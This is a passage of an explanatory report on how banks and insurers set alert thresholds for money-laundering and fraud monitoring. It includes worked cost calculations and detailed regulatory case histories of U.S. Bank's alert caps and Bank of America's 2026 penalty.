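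Their answer is to concentrate on cases where the insurer can stop a payment. One claim was for a damaged sports car worth about $80,000, whose electronics carried the identity of a vehicle reported stolen abroad. Refusing such a claim avoids a loss of known size, even if the wider harm is unknown. The insurer also needs grounds to suspect fraud, because under rules against tipping off a suspect it cannot refuse a claim on suspicion of money laundering alone.

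A bank that can't estimate L can still work out what its threshold implies about L. If a review costs $40 and r is 0.8, a bank that chooses B over A is valuing a recognized case at less than about $3,800. Senior managers can say whether they would defend that figure, even if they don't know the right one.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule compares p with a cutoff, so it works only if the score is a calibrated probability. If every score is twice the true probability, a cutoff of 1% sends analysts some accounts with only a 0.5% chance of being suspicious. For accounts at the cutoff, the bank then pays twice as much as it intended for each suspicious one it finds.

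Common training methods can cause far larger errors. Because suspicious accounts are rare, developers often give them extra weight so that the model doesn't learn to label every account harmless. Suppose they weight the invented bank's 1,000 suspicious accounts to count as much as its 999,000 harmless ones. An account with a true probability of 1% would then get a score of about 0.91. If the bank applied its 1% cutoff to these scores, it would flag accounts with a true probability as low as about one in 100,000, far below the average account's risk of one in 1,000.

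A bank can legitimately change the balance of its training data if it takes the change into account when using the model's scores. Elkan proves a theorem showing how to change the proportion of harmless examples so that the model's decisions reflect the costs of errors. The danger is that one team reweights the data and another reads the resulting scores as probabilities.

### A fixed number of alerts

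The bank could avoid both problems by reviewing the 5,595 highest-scoring accounts each month, whatever their scores. This requires only a good ranking, and managers would know the workload in advance. But the number of reviews would no longer depend on the amount of risk. The bank would skip accounts in a bad month that it would have reviewed in an ordinary one, and in a quiet month analysts would review alerts that weren't worth $40 of their time.

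Goldar and colleagues evaluated their models this way. Fremtind wouldn't disclose its exact capacity but considered it realistic to investigate between 2% and 6% of claims. The best model captured almost two-thirds of the known laundering cases, on a weighted average of its results for the top 2%, 4% and 6% of claims. Ranking the claims at random would have captured 4%. The researchers trained this model on all claims that remained suspicious after a fraud investigation. A model trained only on the few laundering cases captured 53%.

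A daily or hourly cap on alerts can exclude the highest-scoring ones, because they may arrive after the cap is full. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) gives an example from software that detects computer intrusions. With a cap of ten alerts, the system dropped both alerts from a real attack because earlier alerts had filled the queue, and a higher cap recovered them. The paper presents this as a counterexample, not as an estimate of how often caps fail.

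### Thresholds that vary by amount or customer

If L depends on the amount at stake, the cost rule already gives a different threshold for each transaction. With a $40 review and an r of 0.8, a bank that stood to lose the whole payment would review a $500 transfer if the probability of fraud was at least 10%, and a $50,000 transfer if it was at least 0.1%. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) describes Elkan's work with Bianca Zadrozny on situations where the cost and the probability both vary from case to case and the bank has to estimate them.

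Deng found that among automatically approved payments in one set of card data, the fraudulent share by value was about three times the share by number. In a set of blockchain transactions, it was less than a twentieth of the share by number. Setting a single threshold by the number of frauds would therefore understate the losses in the first case and greatly overstate them in the second.

Criminals can evade a threshold based on amount by splitting their transfers. Banks keep their alert thresholds confidential for this reason, but employees sometimes help launderers and may reveal them. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) proposes a test for leaks that compares the actual distribution of transactions with the one a bank would expect if launderers did not know the threshold. An unusual cluster of transactions just below the threshold would suggest that they knew it.

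A difference in crime rates alone does not justify separate thresholds for groups of customers. If the score is calibrated within each group, p already reflects that difference. A separate threshold makes sense if reviews of one group take longer, if analysts recognize fewer of its true cases, or if the losses are larger. If the score is too high for one group, it is better to correct the score than to set a separate threshold.

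### Analyst hours in a Rwandan study

In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) convert alert rates into staffing needs. Their design follows Rwanda's regulations, but instead of Rwandan data they used SAML-D, a synthetic set of about 9.5 million transactions. They tested their models on the most recent 1.43 million, of which about 1,697 were laundering.

A simple rule flagged very large transactions and those that crossed a border. It caught 525 laundering transactions and raised almost 152,000 false alerts. The researchers set a threshold for the machine-learning model, aiming for about 90% of its alerts to be true. The model raised 72 alerts, 64 of them true, and missed 96% of the laundering.

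To estimate the workload, Nahimana and Gaba assumed 20 minutes per alert, six productive hours per analyst per day, and same-day review of every alert. At an assumed 5 million transactions a day, the rule would raise about 533,000 alerts, which would take about 178,000 hours to review. The model would raise 255 alerts, enough to keep about 14 analysts busy. Nahimana and Gaba call all of these assumptions hypothetical and say real figures should replace them before anyone makes claims about deployment.

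Most of this saving comes from the strict threshold. The researchers also report how much laundering the same model would catch if analysts reviewed the top 1%, 3% or 5% of transactions, which shows how much more each additional batch of alerts would catch.

| Batch of alerts, in order of score | Alerts in the batch | True alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 72 | 72 | 64 | 89% |
| The rest of the top 1% | 14,185 | about 172 | 1.2% |
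| From the top 1% to the top 3% | 28,513 | about 193 | 0.7% |
| From the top 3% to the top 5% | 28,514 | about 151 | 0.5% |

At the top 5%, the model would catch about 580 cases with some 71,000 alerts, which is more laundering than the rule caught, with less than half as many alerts. This advantage is much smaller than the staffing comparison suggests, and at 5 million transactions a day the model would still produce 250,000 alerts daily. The 90% precision target also ignores the consequences of missing a case. In the second batch, finding each additional case would take about 27 hours of review. A bank might well consider that worthwhile, but a target for average precision doesn't weigh the extra review time against the benefit of catching another case.

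### When reviews have a deadline

A bank can have enough analyst hours per month on average and still run short on a busy afternoon. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where a completed transfer is final. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the transfer goes through.

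The researchers compared several rules on the same simulated transfers. One used a fixed alert threshold, and the software blocked transfers above a second, higher threshold without review. Another raised its alert threshold as the queue grew. With six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the first rule and 22% under the second, compared with 79% if the bank did nothing. The first rule did better because it blocked the highest-scoring transfers without using any of the analysts' time.

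With three analysts, the losses were 32% and 31%, too close to tell apart. Under the fixed rule, 77% of alerts now expired before anyone reviewed them, compared with 12% under the queue-aware rule. The queue-aware rule seemed to do better in an exploratory run with four analysts, but ten new runs did not confirm this. The simulation shows that the fixed rule loses its advantage as the team shrinks, but it does not identify the team size at which a bank should switch rules.

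Scheduling had a larger effect than the choice of rule in some comparisons. With the same total analyst hours, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired when the simulated bank spread its analysts evenly over the day, compared with 2% when it matched their shifts to the arrival of transfers.

The simulation also shows that the overall ranking can improve while alerts become less precise. AUC, a standard measure of ranking quality, is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest transfer. Removing certain data about the receiving account raised the AUC from 0.94 to 0.99 but cut the fixed rule's precision from 6.3% to 2.8%. Analysts see only the top of the ranking, while the AUC depends mostly on the millions of honest transfers below it.

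Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume how well and how quickly analysts work. In their model, a typical review takes six minutes, and analysts stop 55% of scams in which the victim authorized the payment and 85% of account takeovers. The results on capacity depend on these assumptions and apply less directly to money-laundering alerts, which usually wait in a backlog instead of expiring.

### Why alert numbers change

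A threshold that suits the staff one month may not suit them the next because of drift, a change over time in customers' or criminals' behavior that makes past data a poorer guide. Nahimana and Gaba expect drift in Rwanda from new products, harvests, remittance seasons, public holidays and launderers who adapt.

The number of alerts depends mostly on harmless customers. Suppose the invented bank uses threshold B, and a holiday makes so many customers look unusual that the false-alarm rate doubles to 1%. The number of alerts rises from 5,595 to 10,590, and the bank needs 44 analysts instead of 23, although crime has not increased. If the number of suspicious accounts doubles instead, the system raises only about 600 more alerts. A surge in alerts is therefore weak evidence of a surge in crime, and crime can change even when the number of alerts is steady.

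A threshold that adapts to the queue can also fail. In the Pix simulation, the queue-aware threshold could not rise above 0.999. When the researchers made the scores noisier, so many transfers scored above that limit that nearly all alerts expired. The rule also failed when fraud rose to five times its original level and the team stayed the same size.

### Cases nobody opens

The example supplies the invented bank's detection rates. A real bank would have to estimate its own from records that contain outcomes only for the accounts its analysts opened, a problem called selective labels.

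In the first month, the bank uses threshold B and its analysts open 5,595 accounts. If they recognize 95% of the true cases among them, the records show 570 suspicious accounts, all flagged by the system. The detection rate appears to be 100%, even though the system missed 400 of the 1,000 true cases. Nobody opened the other 994,405 accounts, so the developers label them harmless when they train the next version of the model. The new model learns that accounts like the 400 missed ones are harmless and gives them lower scores, which makes analysts even less likely to open one. If the developers then test the new model on the same records, it will do well partly because it repeats the old model's mistakes.

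The bank can use its records to estimate the effect of raising the threshold, because analysts have already reviewed the alerts it would lose. But nobody has reviewed the accounts between A and B, so the bank can't estimate the effect of lowering the threshold from B to A, and its data don't include the 1.3% on which it should base that decision.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal treatment of this problem in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the problem is worse when the people who chose the cases knew things that the data don't record. For example, a branch employee may refer a customer who seemed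 nervous at the counter. Two accounts with identical data can then carry very different risks.

Fremtind's records have the same gap. The insurer settles 99.9% of claims without an investigation and treats them as legitimate, so the model's two-thirds is a share of only the laundering that staff found. Investigations also varied in frequency over time, perhaps because of staffing or pressure from regulators. A model could learn to recognize periods with many investigations instead of laundering. Goldar and colleagues reduced this risk by removing legitimate claims from periods with few investigations.

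### Random review and its cost

The remedy is to review some unflagged accounts at random. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud. The insurer kept choosing claims with the same characteristics, and after 1,000 investigations its estimates had settled on the wrong values. An insurer that chose claims at random, weighted by their predicted probability of fraud, learned the correct values. The example had only two claim characteristics, and the researchers did not prove that their method always works. But it shows that more investigations won't necessarily correct a model that selects every case investigated.

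When the bank is more likely to review some accounts than others, it has to correct for this. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which the true average is 0.5. If reviewers check every case with a score above 0.5 and almost none below it, the simple average of the checked cases is about 0.75. Weighting each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of selection removes this bias.

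Random review takes a lot of analyst time when cases are rare. Under threshold B, about one in 2,500 unflagged accounts is suspicious. A random sample of 1,000 would take 500 hours to review, and about two times in three it would contain no suspicious accounts. If the bank found none, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that it was missing fewer than about 3,000 cases, when the true number is 400. The sample would need about 7,450 accounts to have a 95% chance of including at least one suspicious account. Reviewing them would take 31 analysts a month, which is more than the whole team working on B's alerts. Banks can save time by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases should be more common, but that reveals little about kinds of crime that the model scores very low.

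More random auditing can also reduce the total number of payments people review, up to a point, if it gives a bank the evidence to leave low-risk payments to the software. Deng tested this on online payments whose outcomes became known after three days. When the simulated bank audited 5% of payments at random, people had to review 27.0% of all payments, including those audits. At an audit rate of 10%, the total fell to 23.2% because the bank had enough evidence to approve more payments automatically. The total rose to 29.5% at a rate of 20% and 37.6% at 30%, because the extra audits used up the time that automation had saved.

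Deng assumes that an audit eventually reveals whether a payment was fraudulent. A money-laundering analyst who reviews a random account may not recognize laundering in it. *AMLgentex* (2025) points out that a report to the authorities doesn't confirm a crime either, and that news of a conviction rarely reaches the bank promptly, if at all. Random review can therefore show a bank how many cases below the threshold its analysts would have recognized, but not how many they would have missed.

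## U.S. Bank, 2004 to 2014: alert numbers fixed to fit the staff

The invented bank in the worked example could choose a threshold and then hire enough analysts for it. U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, instead kept its team of investigators small and limited its alerts to what they could handle. Its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, admitted this in February 2018 when it settled criminal charges. The *Statement of Facts* it agreed with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York quotes memos and emails in which employees discussed the limits, tested them and decided to stop testing.

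### Quotas, caps and a 90-day rule

In April 2004 the bank began using SearchSpace, a commercial program for monitoring transactions. Its Security Blanket tool scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. From 2005, the bank also used SearchSpace to run "queries", fixed rules that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity. Nothing in the agreed facts suggests that either tool used machine learning, but a quota works the same way however the scores are produced.

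On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, rather than one for every transaction above a chosen risk level. Although the bank grew, it cut the monthly number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. The usual reason given in the project memos was sensible on its own: queries were more likely to find suspicious activity, so investigators should spend their time on those.

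But the bank had only 22 queries, and it also capped the six that produced the most alerts. The minutes of the meetings on queries contain no reason for these caps. For several wire transfer queries, staff used a "triage" process to choose which alerts to investigate. This process had no written procedure until a regulator asked about it in 2014. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers triggered wire alerts, though the count may include duplicates. The bank reviewed fewer than 100 of these customers.

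A third limit applied to repeat alerts. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) explains that if an account had triggered an alert in the past 90 days, a query could not generate a new one, however suspicious the new activity looked. The rule applied whether or not the first alert had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). A review of three queries in 2013 concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts, though some of those may have concerned customers the bank was already investigating.

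There is a good case for suppressing some repeat alerts, since the clinicians in Ancker's study accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. A safer rule would suppress a new alert only if an analyst had cleared the last one and the new activity resembled it, neither of which U.S. Bank required.

For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, prosecutors counted 32 and FinCEN counted 30. Compliance and personnel staff complained that the bank paid investigators less than the market rate and that competitors were hiring them away. But an ordinary increase in hiring would not have cleared the wire alerts of June 2013. If each review took half an hour and each investigator worked 120 hours a month, as the worked example assumes, 57,000 reviews would have needed about 240 investigators.

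### Testing below the line

Below-threshold testing checks what an alert limit misses. Investigators review a sample of cases that fell just short of the threshold, as if they were alerts, and the bank counts how many deserve a report. For example, if a rule flags customers who wire more than $50,000 abroad in a month, the sample could come from those who wired between $45,000 and $50,000. If the bank caps the number of alerts, the sample comes from the cases that would have been next.

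The bank should pick cases at random within that band and test each rule separately, because an average over several rules can hide a badly placed threshold in one of them. The investigators who handle ordinary alerts should do the reviews, preferably with the test cases mixed unmarked into their normal work. Investigators who can recognize a test case have a reason not to find anything suspicious, because they know a finding would bring their team more alerts.

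The bank should also decide before the test which results would lead it to change the threshold. The cost rule gives a break-even rate, the share of true cases at which the expected benefit of a review equals its cost. If the whole range of plausible rates is above break-even, the bank should lower the threshold and test the next band down. If the whole range is below break-even, the bank can leave the threshold where it is. If the range includes the break-even rate, the bank needs a larger sample.

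U.S. Bank ran tests of this kind on several queries from at least 2007. On December 1, 2009, its anti-money-laundering officer described the results in a memo to the chief compliance officer. Each month his department tested a small sample of cases that fell less than 10% outside the alert threshold. By October it had tested 47, and 17 of them had led to a SAR.

The officer gave this rate as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. He may have mistyped a digit, though 26% would also fit 12 reports from 47 cases or 17 from 65. The prosecutors quoted his figure without correcting it. If the bank chose the cases at random, the 95% confidence interval for 17 of 47 is roughly 24% to 50%. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because at either rate about a quarter or more of the cases that the bank was leaving unread just outside its limit would have led to a report.

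Later results were worse. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that SAR rates over the past year had averaged between 30% and 80% on the four queries he tested. FinCEN puts the average at 50%. The agreed facts don't include the sample sizes, which matter most for the highest rate. If 80% meant 8 reports from 10 cases, the true rate could be from about 49% to 94%. In a separate check in about 2014, a consultant sampled 68 accounts that queries had flagged the year before but that fell below the alert limits. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%.

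A SAR records only a suspicion, so none of these rates measures how much crime the bank missed. But the bank's investigators were already overworked and had a strong incentive to find nothing suspicious below the alert thresholds, which makes their results more believable. The rates also seem high given the vendors' claim that 90 to 95% of alerts are false. U.S. Bank had probably set its limits so tightly that even the cases just outside them were among the most suspicious.

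The bank's investigators may therefore have had, in one respect, the kind of queue that people review best in the attention experiments, short and full of real cases. They may well have reviewed their alerts carefully, but limiting the number of alerts lowered the detection rate.

### What a clean sample can prove

A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds 17 reports in 47 cases. Suppose a bank reviews 60 random cases from just below its threshold and none deserves a report. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of drawing 60 clean cases would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. The bank can therefore rule out only rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence. If 2,000 cases a month fall in that band, 100 could still deserve a report.

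Whether that is reassuring depends on the break-even rate, the share of cases that must be true for reviews to be worthwhile. If that rate is 5%, 60 clean cases are just enough to justify leaving the threshold alone, but if it is 1%, the bank needs about 300. When every case reviewed is clean, the upper limit on the rate of true cases is roughly three divided by the number reviewed, which gives 5% for 60 and 1% for 300.

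Pooling cases from different rules makes a clean result look stronger than it is. If the 60 cases include ten from each of six rules, the result for any single rule is consistent with a true rate of up to 26%. A clean result also applies only to the band the bank sampled, and not to transactions that never enter the system.

Far fewer cases are enough to show a bad result. U.S. Bank learned from 47 reviews that its limits were too tight, and those reviews took perhaps a few days of one investigator's time.

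### How the testing ended

The anti-money-laundering officer used the 2009 results to argue for more staff. He told the chief compliance officer that SARs were on course to be 47% above their 2007 level and law enforcement inquiries 123% above theirs, while staff had grown by only 15.6%. He warned that a regulator could easily argue that the tests should lead the bank to investigate more alerts. He asked for a meeting and got no answer. He sent a similar memo in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

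The same shortage blocked other improvements. In July 2010, employees proposed a system that would alert investigators when the bank received a subpoena or other legal demand about a customer. They expected about 340 of these alerts a month. The officer who had been asking for more staff replied that taking on that many new alerts was impractical until the bank had people to work them.

Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. Around April 2012, the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers the tests had identified as suspicious would eventually cross the threshold anyway, and investigators would review them then.

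The employee who came up with this explanation based it on a small sample, in which fewer than half the customers later crossed the threshold. Even if most had crossed it, the explanation would have been a poor one, because it ignored the delay, which gives customers time to move the money. Also, because the caps fix the number of alerts a query can produce, each customer who later makes the cut displaces another, so waiting does not reduce how many suspicious customers go unreviewed.

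According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the staff to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out to protect himself and his supervisor. He knew that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, could ask for the minutes and would disapprove.

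The bank had reason to know that its regulator objected to this practice. An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials that fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff would get them into trouble. In March 2010, the OCC (2010) had also faulted another large bank, Wachovia, for its "emphasis on staffing considerations when setting alert parameters".

### A threshold that reproduced the cap

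A new anti-money-laundering officer joined in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013, staff replaced the limit with score thresholds chosen to reproduce the old total of 500 alerts a month. They kept the same thresholds from then on, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. The caps on queries remained until 2014.

Staff chose the new score threshold by working backward from the number of alerts they wanted, and they made no further adjustments for risk. Unlike a cap, the threshold let the number of alerts rise and fall with customers' behavior. Anyone who inspected only the software's settings would have found an ordinary threshold and no cap. To learn its purpose, they would have had to ask how the bank had picked that score and which cases it had tested on either side of it.

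The former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the program after his promotion in 2010, told the new officers that the OCC knew about the limits and had at least tacitly accepted them. This claim had some basis, since documents the bank gave the OCC in 2008 and 2010 included monthly alert targets and test results. But the bank had not disclosed, even when asked how it managed alerts, that the limits depended on its resources. In 2013 the new officers prepared slides for the chief executive that listed alert caps among the program's weaknesses, and the former chief compliance officer removed the references to them.

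The practice came to light in early 2014, after the OCC assigned a new examiner who had previously worked at the bank. The examiner found evidence that the bank was restricting the alerts it investigated, but could not get full answers for several months.

### Validation by a colleague

Independent validation could have exposed the limits on alert numbers sooner. In such a review, the validator neither runs the monitoring system nor depends on those who run it, and checks whether the system detects what it should. The validator would check that every type of transaction reaches the software, compare the actual settings with the documented ones, ask for the evidence behind each threshold and rerun the tests on activity below it.

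The OCC told U.S. Bank in 2008 that it had not properly validated SearchSpace. The bank then produced a validation, but in 2010 the OCC found that the validator was not independent, because his main job involved the same system. As late as 2013, the employee who managed SearchSpace was writing the validation himself. A colleague read the document and signed to confirm that it made sense. The manager assured him that signing did not mean he was "validating anything". The manager wrote that an outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that the colleague's signature was enough until the regulator forced the bank to pay for one.

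A competent validator would probably have found that some Western Union transfers never entered SearchSpace, so no threshold could have flagged them. U.S. Bank's branches handled these transfers from May 2009 for people who had no account with the bank. In 2012, the branches handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions, about half of them for people without accounts.

In October 2015, the OCC's *Consent Order* (2015) required the bank to use "statistically valid processes" to validate its settings and thresholds, to check the data feeding its systems, and to have adequate staff to investigate alerts. The bank neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings in that order; its admissions came with the 2018 settlement.

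### The late reports

The order also required the bank to review old transactions. These reviews generated 24,179 additional alerts, from which the bank filed 2,121 late SARs covering about $719 million. FinCEN breaks these figures down by the failing that had caused the bank to miss the activity.

| What the look-back examined | Late SARs | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps in the monitoring software | 987 | over $220 million |
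| Queries | 541 | over $90 million |
| Western Union transfers | 431 | over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | over $380 million |

FinCEN attributes the first two groups, 1,528 SARs or 72% of the late reports, to alert suppression. The smallest group accounts for more than half of the total value of the late reports, which is a reason not to judge a monitoring failure by the number of missed reports alone.

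The look-backs produced about one SAR for every 11 alerts, or 9%, far below the 30 to 80% in the bank's own tests. The tests had sampled the cases closest to the threshold, while the look-backs covered a much wider range and several different failings. One SAR can also cover several alerts. A bank therefore shouldn't apply the rate from a sample below the threshold to all alerts below it. If U.S. Bank had applied its 36% to all its unread alerts, it would have greatly overestimated what it was missing.

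Each look-back examined only six-month periods, although the limits had been in place for years. FinCEN concluded that examining the rest of that time would have revealed many more unreported cases, but it did not estimate how many.

More alerts would not have prevented the bank's most notorious failure, which involved Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal payday-lending business through U.S. Bank accounts nominally held by companies belonging to Native American tribes. In April 2011 the system raised an alert on his brother's account. An analyst sent questions to the branch, where an employee was reluctant to bother a valuable customer. With a 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without an answer. That September, after news reports about Tucker, an investigator recommended a deeper look. The bank closed the tribal companies' accounts but filed no SAR on Tucker until prosecutors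 sent a subpoena in November 2013.

### The penalties

Prosecutors charged U.S. Bancorp with two felonies, one for its inadequate program and one for failing to report suspicious activity. They agreed to drop the charges after two years if the bank kept to the settlement. In the press release *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, U.S. Attorney Geoffrey Berman accused the bank of running its program "on the cheap".

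The company paid $613 million in total. The prosecutors' share was $528 million, which included $75 million that the bank paid to the OCC. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million but counted $115 million of the forfeited money toward it, leaving $70 million to pay, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018) explains. The Federal Reserve added $15 million. These sums cover the alert caps, the Tucker case, the Western Union transfers and about 5,000 inaccurate currency reports, so they don't measure the penalty for alert suppression alone.

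In March 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* reports that this was the first time FinCEN had fined a bank compliance officer for his part in such failures. The OCC separately fined him $50,000. According to BankersOnline's *OCC penalizes former U.S. Bank officer*, the OCC found that he had known of critical staff shortages as early as 2009 and had neither acted on them nor raised them with his superiors. He neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

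The OCC faulted LaFontaine for the staffing that made the suppression of alerts necessary and for keeping the problem from his superiors, who could have paid for more investigators.

### Does a limited staff excuse the limits?

Every bank has to limit how many alerts it reviews. A team of 30 can't read 57,000 wire alerts in a month, and a rule that flags so many customers is probably too broad to be useful. The software vendor had recommended a fixed quota. Moving investigators from the Security Blanket to the more productive queries was good management.

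This defense is weak because the bank's own tests showed that the next alerts in line were worth reviewing. At a rate of 36%, investigators would have needed fewer than three extra reviews for each report they filed. Even in the look-backs, they needed only about 11 alerts for each report, compared with 76 reviews for each extra true case in the worked example. A SAR is weaker evidence than the example's known true cases, but the difference in the number of reviews is large. The bank also chose the size of its team. It later spent more than $200 million on its program and employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, so it could have paid for more capacity earlier.

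A bank with limited staff can rank its alerts without concealing the ones it leaves unreviewed. It sets the threshold by risk, generates every alert above it, and sends investigators the most serious ones first. It then records how many alerts they did not reach, tests a sample of those, and gives the results to whoever decides the budget. That person can hire more staff, improve the rules or accept the risk in writing.

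U.S. Bank did some of this for wire transfers, perhaps by accident. The figures of 57,000 and 100 exist because the system had generated those alerts. There is no comparable figure for the Security Blanket, because its quota kept the software from raising any alerts beyond the first 500. A backlog can be ignored too, as in the Bank of America case of 2026, but it at least appears in a report. The below-threshold tests were U.S. Bank's main evidence of what its query caps excluded, and the bank ended them because of what they found.

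Being open about the caps would probably not have made them lawful. FinCEN had already told banks that it considered staff-based caps on alerts reckless, and banks must report suspicious activity however busy their investigators are. But if the bank had told the OCC in 2009 that a third of the cases just outside its limits warranted a report, the regulator could have forced a change years earlier.

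The case gives compliance officers a reason not to test below their alert thresholds. The most damaging evidence against U.S. Bank came from its own tests and from employees' honest memos about them. A bank that had never run those tests would have had no memos for prosecutors to quote. Punishing banks for ignoring test results encourages testing only if banks that run no tests are also punished. The OCC's order addressed this for U.S. Bank by requiring statistical testing of its thresholds.

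## Bank of America, penalised in 2026: alerts that never reached an investigator

Bank of America kept testing cases just below its threshold, whereas U.S. Bank stopped when the results were bad. The tests repeatedly found cases that deserved a report, but Bank of America kept the threshold until December 2023. On October 13, 2026, FinCEN announced a $1.2 billion penalty against Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States. The bank admitted that it had willfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act from at least January 2018 to July 2025, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), an account of FinCEN's order written for other banks.

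The penalties total a little over $1.21 billion. The OCC announced a $750 million penalty on the same day as FinCEN's, the largest in the OCC's history, but FinCEN counts that money toward its own $1.2 billion penalty. The bank therefore owes $450 million under FinCEN's order, according to MundoNow's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). It also agreed to pay $11.6 million to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office, over 475 apparent sanctions violations.

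### Twenty points in 13 months

Bank of America's own monitoring software, Event Processor, gave each alert points, grouped the alerts by customer, and opened a case for an investigator only when a customer's alerts reached 20 points within 13 months. It generally did not send single alerts to anyone, whereas in the process described at the start an analyst opens every alert. Legal 500 quotes FinCEN's finding that the 20-point threshold was "initially set by stakeholder judgment", which presumably means managers agreed on a number without testing it first.

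Grouping a customer's alerts can help an investigator spot a pattern that no single alert would show, and it saves her from opening the same account repeatedly. But it adds a second threshold between the alert and the investigator, and the points given to each kind of alert matter as much as that threshold.

The customers and points in this example are invented. An electronics exporter has alerts for patterns that FinCEN associated with Chinese money-laundering networks, such as paying off credit cards held by unrelated people. A restaurant deposits a lot of cash during a busy season.

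| Kind of alert | Exporter's alerts in 13 months | Restaurant's alerts in 13 months | Points each, setting 1 | Points each, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cash deposit | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Payment of a stranger's credit card | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wire to China marked "for goods" | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Exporter's total** | | | **18** | **37** |
| **Restaurant's total** | | | **20** | **20** |

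Under setting 1, investigators review the restaurant but not the exporter, although the software raised 14 alerts on the exporter and four on the restaurant. Under setting 2, both customers get a case. Lowering the threshold to 18 would also have opened a case on the exporter, but it would have done the same for every other customer with 18 or 19 points. Changing the threshold only alters how far down the list investigators go, because the points determine the order of the customers.

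The bank's actual settings had the same weakness as setting 1. Its internal tests repeatedly found that Event Processor gave just one point to certain high-risk factors. Because points expire after 13 months, a customer who triggers a single one-point alert every month never has more than 13 points and could continue indefinitely without being investigated.

Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage arm, relied on the same software. According to AML Intelligence, it investigated only groups that scored at least 20. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports that Merrill had delegated most of its anti-money-laundering work to its parent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Merrill for failing to file numerous SARs between April 2020 and September 2024. Merrill neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

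A brokerage's customers move money differently from a bank's depositors, so there was little reason to expect one threshold to suit both. Merrill had already made a similar mistake. Between 2009 and 2019 it failed to file nearly 1,500 SARs because it applied the $25,000 reporting limit for national banks instead of the $5,000 limit for brokers. The SEC and the industry regulator FINRA each fined it $6 million, according to The Messenger's *Merrill Lynch and Parent Bank of America Fined $12 Million by Regulators*.

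### "Permissible" losses

When the bank tested groups that scored just below 20 points, 38% to 45% of them led to a SAR, which leaves little doubt that the threshold was too high. In 2009, U.S. Bank found a similar rate, 36%, just outside its own limits.

The bank recalibrated the system in 2021, but mostly in the wrong direction, lowering the risk weights on balance and leaving the threshold at 20. It described the change in terms of "case load reduction", with a "permissible" loss of SARs. Lower weights have the same effect as a higher threshold, but anyone who checked only the threshold would have missed the change. If a bank cuts every weight by a fifth, for example, reaching 20 points becomes as hard as reaching 25 was before.

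In 2023 a test again revealed gaps in the system. The bank's global head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat it, and the second test found that Event Processor was "working as intended". Repeating a test can be justified, for example by an error in the sample, but repeating only the tests that go badly makes a bad threshold more likely to pass. If such a threshold has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 36% chance of passing at least one of two and a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. A bank that repeats a test should therefore report both results and say what it changed between them.

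### How much a threshold may miss

FinCEN criticized the bank for speaking of permissible losses, and also for having no objective false-negative tolerance for most of the period. A false-negative tolerance is a stated limit on how much reportable activity a threshold may miss. The two criticisms are consistent, even though every threshold misses something, because a bank with a risk-based tolerance sets that limit first, then chooses the threshold and hires staff to meet it. Bank of America seems to have started with the caseload it wanted and then called the resulting losses permissible.

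The cost rule from the worked example is one way to set the limit. The bank later estimated that a lower threshold would require about 16,000 more investigations a month and roughly 750 more staff. If each person works 120 hours a month, an investigation takes about 5.6 hours and, at the $80 an hour assumed earlier, costs $450. If senior managers decide that no more than 5% of the groups just below the threshold may deserve a report, they value finding a reportable case at no more than about $9,000, which is the cost of the 20 investigations needed on average to find one. By the same calculation, leaving groups unread when 38% of them deserve a report makes sense only if finding one is worth less than about $1,200.

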